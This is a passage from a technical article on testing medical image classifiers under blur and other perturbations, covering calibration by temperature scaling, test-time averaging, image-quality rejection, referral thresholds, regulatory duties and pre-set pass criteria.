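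Some of this gain may have little clinical value, because the rotations and tilts went up to 90°. Under perturbation, the X-ray networks trained only on clean images kept high recall but lost precision, so they raised more false alarms for pneumonia. This is a bias towards positive answers, although the paper describes it as favouring negative ones. Pneumonia made up 74% of the training images, so the networks may have been defaulting to the more common class.

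A classifier trained on the test suite can also learn its particular perturbations. Di Salvo and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on the corruptions in their own benchmark, and its mean AUC on corrupted images rose by 9.2 points. When they excluded the whole category under test from training, such as every kind of blur, the gain was 4.0 points. A generic augmentation method that used no medical knowledge gained 3.9 points. A developer who trains on the test suite should therefore exclude at least one family of perturbations from training and test on it. Otherwise the gain will look larger than it is, by about a factor of two in this study.

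Neither study reports confidence on errors, so whether such training stops confidence from rising is unknown. Some improvement is plausible because the usual training loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true mix of diagnoses among images that look alike. A network that has seen blurred scans with and without drusen can learn that a blurred scan may not show whether drusen are present. If most of the blurred scans are normal, the network will still be highly confident in "normal". If class frequencies differ in the clinic, correcting for them is the better fix. Images in which a perturbation completely hides the disease are poor training examples for detection, since the network can learn to match their labels only by using shortcuts or memorising the images.

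### Rescaling the confidence

Temperature scaling is much cheaper than retraining. It divides every logit by one number $T$, which the developer chooses on labelled validation images, and a $T$ above 1 lowers every confidence. With two classes and a margin $\gamma$, the new confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma/T}} .$$

This can greatly improve calibration. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) cites an earlier study of cervical cells by the same group, in which the method cut calibration error by 85 to 95% in every network tested without changing the networks' ability to discriminate.

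In a two-class task, temperature scaling cannot change how images rank by confidence, because a larger margin gives a higher confidence at any temperature. For example, if blur raises the confidence of a persistent error from 0.70 to 0.79 at $T = 1$, it raises it from 0.60 to 0.66 at $T = 2$, and the error still overtakes the same correct predictions. A threshold of 0.80 at $T = 1$ accepts the same images as a threshold of 0.67 at $T = 2$. If the hospital keeps the threshold at 0.80 after scaling, it accepts fewer errors only because it accepts fewer predictions overall.

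With three or more classes, temperature scaling can slightly change how images rank by confidence. In an example from *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), two images have confidences of 0.576 and 0.512, but at a temperature of 3 these become 0.411 and 0.428, which reverses their order. According to the paper, this reversal requires a particular pattern among the lower-ranked classes and probably affects few images. Kalita and Singh's error-detection AUROC was 0.876 with and without scaling.

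*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) found that, for models that label every pixel, temperature scaling had a neutral to negative effect on the choice of cases to hand over to a person. Developers also normally fit the temperature $T$ on clean images. If blur makes the classifier more overconfident, that temperature is too low for blurred images, but one fitted on blurred images would make the classifier underconfident on clean ones.

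### Averaging over altered copies

Perturbed copies are more useful for improving the confidence score than for checking it. The software averages the probabilities over the original image and several copies, and uses the average as the new confidence. Suppose a classifier gives "normal" a probability of 0.90 on the original, 0.55 on a slightly shifted copy and 0.20 on a mirrored one. The average is 0.55, so the software would send the case to a person.

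In Kalita and Singh's tests on 14 networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, averaging the predicted probabilities over mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each image raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.920 to 0.939. No other score that used perturbed copies beat plain confidence on clean images. For 13 other networks in which only the final layer was new, the AUROC was 0.865 with or without averaging. The method needs one extra run per copy, and it can't help with an error that every copy shares. If three copies of an abnormal image get probabilities of 0.85, 0.88 and 0.91 for "normal", the average is 0.88, so the error is no easier to detect.

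Averaging in heavily blurred copies would include predictions that a perturbation test has shown to be overconfident. Small shifts are safer, and a developer can check them first with the paired table described earlier.

### Rejecting poor images and referring cases

An image-quality check runs before the classifier. It measures sharpness, exposure or noise, and flags the image for a retake or a human reader if the value is too poor. It can help catch confident errors because it doesn't depend on the classifier's confidence. A blurred X-ray fails the check even if the classifier would label it normal with 99% confidence.

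The perturbation suite can supply the cut-off for the image-quality check. If accepted errors stay within the limit up to 1.5 mm of motion blur but exceed it at 2 mm, the check should reject images about as blurred as those at 2 mm. The quality measure should be simple and tested on real poor-quality images, since the vision-language models in the study by Ouaari and colleagues hardly lowered their quality ratings when the brightness changed. When an image is rejected, a dermatologist can photograph the mole again in seconds, but repeating an X-ray exposes the patient to more radiation, so it is often better to have a person read the existing X-ray.

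Neither checking image quality nor referring low-confidence cases catches confident errors on good images. Shu and colleagues suggest accepting stable cases automatically and sending the least stable to a clinician. That would add about a quarter of all images to the clinician's list, most of them from patients without the disease, and would still miss stable errors such as those on the retinal scans.

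The acceptance threshold also needs to be set using local data. When Chapagai and colleagues applied thresholds tuned at the NIH to Stanford images, the convolutional network's sensitivity for oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42% at the NIH to under 1% at Stanford. The network still ranked patients with oedema above those without it fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83. This is another reason to test on labelled local images as well as perturbed ones.

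To estimate how many errors pass every filter, a hospital can have clinicians read a random sample of the accepted cases without seeing the classifier's answers. If they find no classifier errors in 300 cases, the error rate among accepted cases is probably below 1%. Random selection matters because selecting cases by confidence or stability would again miss confident, stable errors.

### Setting pass criteria before the test

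European law requires developers to define limits of this kind, but neither it nor the standard and guidance described below specifies how much accuracy a classifier may lose under blur. Article 9 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and requires developers to declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, already requires manufacturers to state in their risk management plan which risks they will accept. The guiding principles on machine learning that the US, Canadian and British device regulators published in 2021 call for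 testing under clinically relevant conditions, but they are not binding.

The developer and the hospital therefore have to choose the limits, and should do so before anyone sees the results. The table applies example limits to the invented 200-image test from earlier. A screening tool that works without a radiologist would need stricter ones.

| Quantity | Example limit | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
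| Loss of accuracy | whole 95% interval below 5 points | 7 points (2 to 12) | fail |
| Accepted errors, as a share of all images | rise of at most 1 point | 3.5% to 9% | fail |
| Persistent errors above the threshold | rise of at most 0.5 points | 6 to 11 images, or 2.5 points | fail |
| Mean confidence on persistent errors | whole 95% interval below +0.05 | +0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) | investigate |

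The first limit applies to the whole interval because a small test could otherwise pass by being too imprecise to detect a loss. The second and third limits need intervals too, but here the observed rises already exceed those limits.

The last row leads to an investigation instead of a failure for two reasons. As shown earlier, random shifts alone can raise confidence on persistent errors. A developer could also meet the limit by raising the temperature, which shrinks every change in confidence without making any decision safer. The two rows on accepted errors are harder to manipulate if the tester resets the threshold after any rescaling to accept the same share of clean images as before.

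These limits determine how many images the test needs. Suppose a perturbation makes 5% of predictions newly wrong and corrects 4%, for a true accuracy loss of 1 point. To have an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that the loss is below 3 points, the test needs about 1,400 images from different patients. To show that fewer than 2% of accepted predictions are wrong when the true figure is 1%, it needs about 1,000 accepted predictions. A set of 200 images can be enough to show that a classifier is bad, but it is hardly ever enough to show that a good one meets the limits.

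Requiring a classifier to pass all 62 of the suite's combinations would also be too strict. If the results were independent, a good classifier with a 98% chance of passing each one would pass them all only 29% of the time. A more sensible approach is to set limits for a handful of combinations that the hospital's own machines produce, at levels where readers can still make the diagnosis, and to report the others without a limit.

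Developers usually retrain a classifier that fails and submit it for testing again. If they have seen which images it got wrong, a second test on the same images partly measures how well they fixed those cases. The repeat test needs images from new patients, and preferably a perturbation the developers did not know about.
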